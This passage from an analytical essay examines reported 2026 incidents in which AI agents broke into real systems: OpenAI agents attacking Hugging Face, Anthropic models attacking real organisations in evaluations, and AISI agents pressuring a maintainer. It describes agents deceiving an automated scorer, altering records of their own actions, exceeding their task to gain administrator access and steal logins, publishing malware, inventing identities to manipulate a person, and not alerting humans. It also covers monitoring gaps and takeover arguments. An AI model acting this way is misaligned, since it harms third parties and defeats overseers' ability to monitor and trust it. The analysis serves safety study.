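The agents also often coordinated poorly. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Another accidentally impersonated a colleague and set off an action nobody had intended. Several used very little data to predict when their machines would next reset and were wrong, and others apparently crashed their own machines while experimenting. By 13 July, the group still had no general way to fool the scorer.

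Nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, and they often understood each other's cryptic messages at once. That probably made organising them much easier than keeping human accomplices loyal.

Sharing discoveries does change the earlier arithmetic about how errors compound. Suppose each of *n* agents independently has a chance *p* of getting past a difficult step, and the first to succeed tells the others. The group gets past it with probability

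1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each agent has a 1% chance of success, one agent will probably fail, but with 700 independent attempts there is about a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeds. The gain is smaller if copies tend to fail at the same step. In the Hugging Face attack, a few agents made the main breakthroughs and hundreds of others followed.

More attempts also increase the chance of discovery. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of alerting the defenders, 700 attempts have about a 97% chance of alerting them. A large group is therefore well suited to steps it can retry quietly, but not to steps where one mistake exposes the whole group. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack.

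### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but suspect an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The company had caught the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

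At least one agent misread the lockout. It guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Skeptics expect this kind of mistake from a system with little practice against human opponents.

On 19 July, OpenAI finally noticed the activity that led it to its own agents, and it linked them to Hugging Face a day later. It had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents in an earlier round of the test, and the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, agents overloaded a shared service and knocked it out. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. New agents were exchanging messages the next day.

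This counts against the skeptics' expectation that clumsy early failures will put people on guard. The agents caused an outage, but the response to it did not prevent a much more serious attack the following week. OpenAI responded more strongly to the attack, withdrawing the internal model, stopping training of it and its derivatives, and extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. In hindsight, OpenAI says, the new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

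On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI shut this down the next day and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. This fell far short of lasting control, but it shows that one group of agents can build on another's work without planning to.

### Restraint that bent

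Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. In its reasoning, one called the task impossible and wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

Some restraints lasted longer than others. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for private data, an agent that had made some of the attack's main discoveries vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent dropped it. An agent can therefore break one restraint and still keep another, which matters because seizing power may require breaking several.

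None of the agents alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. The agents put great effort into altering records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain small successful tests of this. But they were trying to deceive the automated scorer and seldom thought about hiding from people. They also left their plans in their written reasoning, where investigators could read them. This is little evidence of skill at long-term secrecy, though it does not show how well they would have done if they had tried to fool people.

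### Mistaking the real world for a test

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Each model was doing a standard security exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake.

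The models used basic techniques and were trying throughout to complete the exercise. They differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In all four of its runs, that the system was real | Carried on attacking |
| Claude Mythos 5 | That it might be on the real internet, then that it was not | Published a malicious software package |
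| An internal research model | Late in its run, that the system was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 was impressively persistent but showed poor judgement. It reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, from which it collected login details. Along the way, the model had tried and failed to raise money for a phone number it wanted for opening an account.

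Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. That view is reasonable for a model that sincerely believed its targets were fictional, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic says the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

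These mistakes complicate the symmetry objection. Unfamiliar situations did cause errors, as skeptics expect, but the model was wrong about where it was and whom it could hurt, and its technical skill remained intact. Mythos 5 believed that nothing was real, so it had no reason to hold back. The Hugging Face agents' false belief about the scorer gave them a reason to attack. Poor judgement would make a long takeover campaign less likely to succeed, but it can also lead a model to do harm that a better-informed model would have avoided.

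### Pressure on a stranger

AISI's case involved an attempt to manipulate a person. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges, according to its technical paper, which Willison quotes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging which model was more reckless would also require knowing how many runs each had.

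*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

The agents' instructions did not specify what they were forbidden to do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This explains some of the behaviour, but few people would need to be told not to invent identities to pressure a stranger. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated.

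This case comes closest of these to the social skills a takeover would require. The agents thought of a plausible tactic for influencing someone, which human fraudsters also use, but it didn't work. A single failed campaign can't show how often such tactics would succeed, particularly against a tired or careless maintainer. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and Cyber Daily reports that AISI began investigating within an hour. AISI then ended the tests.

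AISI counted these actions even though they failed. Suppose, as an invented example, that an older model completes an attack nobody asked for in 6% of simulated runs and a newer model does so in 29%. The newer model could have less restraint or more skill, and a count of completed attacks alone could not show which.

Both figures correspond to *g* × (1 − *q*) in the earlier formula. If the older model attempted the attack in 30% of runs and completed 20% of its attempts, the newer one could reach 29% with the same restraint and much more skill. If the older model instead attempted it in 10% of runs and completed 60% of its attempts, the newer one could reach 29% with the same skill by attempting it in about 48% of runs. The danger would rise equally in both cases, but developers would need to fix different things. Of the three Anthropic models in the real cases, the newest behaved best, but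 Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from isolated incidents.

### How much the cases support each side

Defenders can point out that nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they did it effectively. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. The cases show that an AI can stay competent after it leaves its assigned task. The agents also found an opening for themselves, which the blackmail simulations and AISI's 32-step network attack did not require.

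Skeptics have a strong argument that these cases show skill at hacking, since developers train models heavily in it and every agent was already working on a security test. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. No agent is known to have sought lasting power, and the one known attempt to manipulate a maintainer failed. However, Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, so the agents' narrow aims here are weak evidence about what they would do with a larger opportunity.

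The cases are therefore good evidence of danger from lapses like the one in the server example, where an agent needs only technical skill. They are much weaker evidence about a campaign against people who know they are under attack. Once Hugging Face responded, it ended its part of the episode within days.

They also cannot show how often agents misuse openings. Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006 is not the rate at which models misbehave when they can, because most of those runs probably never brought a model near a real target. But incident reports also leave out agents that see an opening and go back to work, since there is nothing to report.

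The sample is also biased towards incidents that are easier to detect. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it searched its records in July, though the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. The Hugging Face attack was discovered because it was large and noisy. A quieter agent, or one working outside the security tests that these companies searched, would be less likely to appear in the record, and nobody knows how many such cases there have been.
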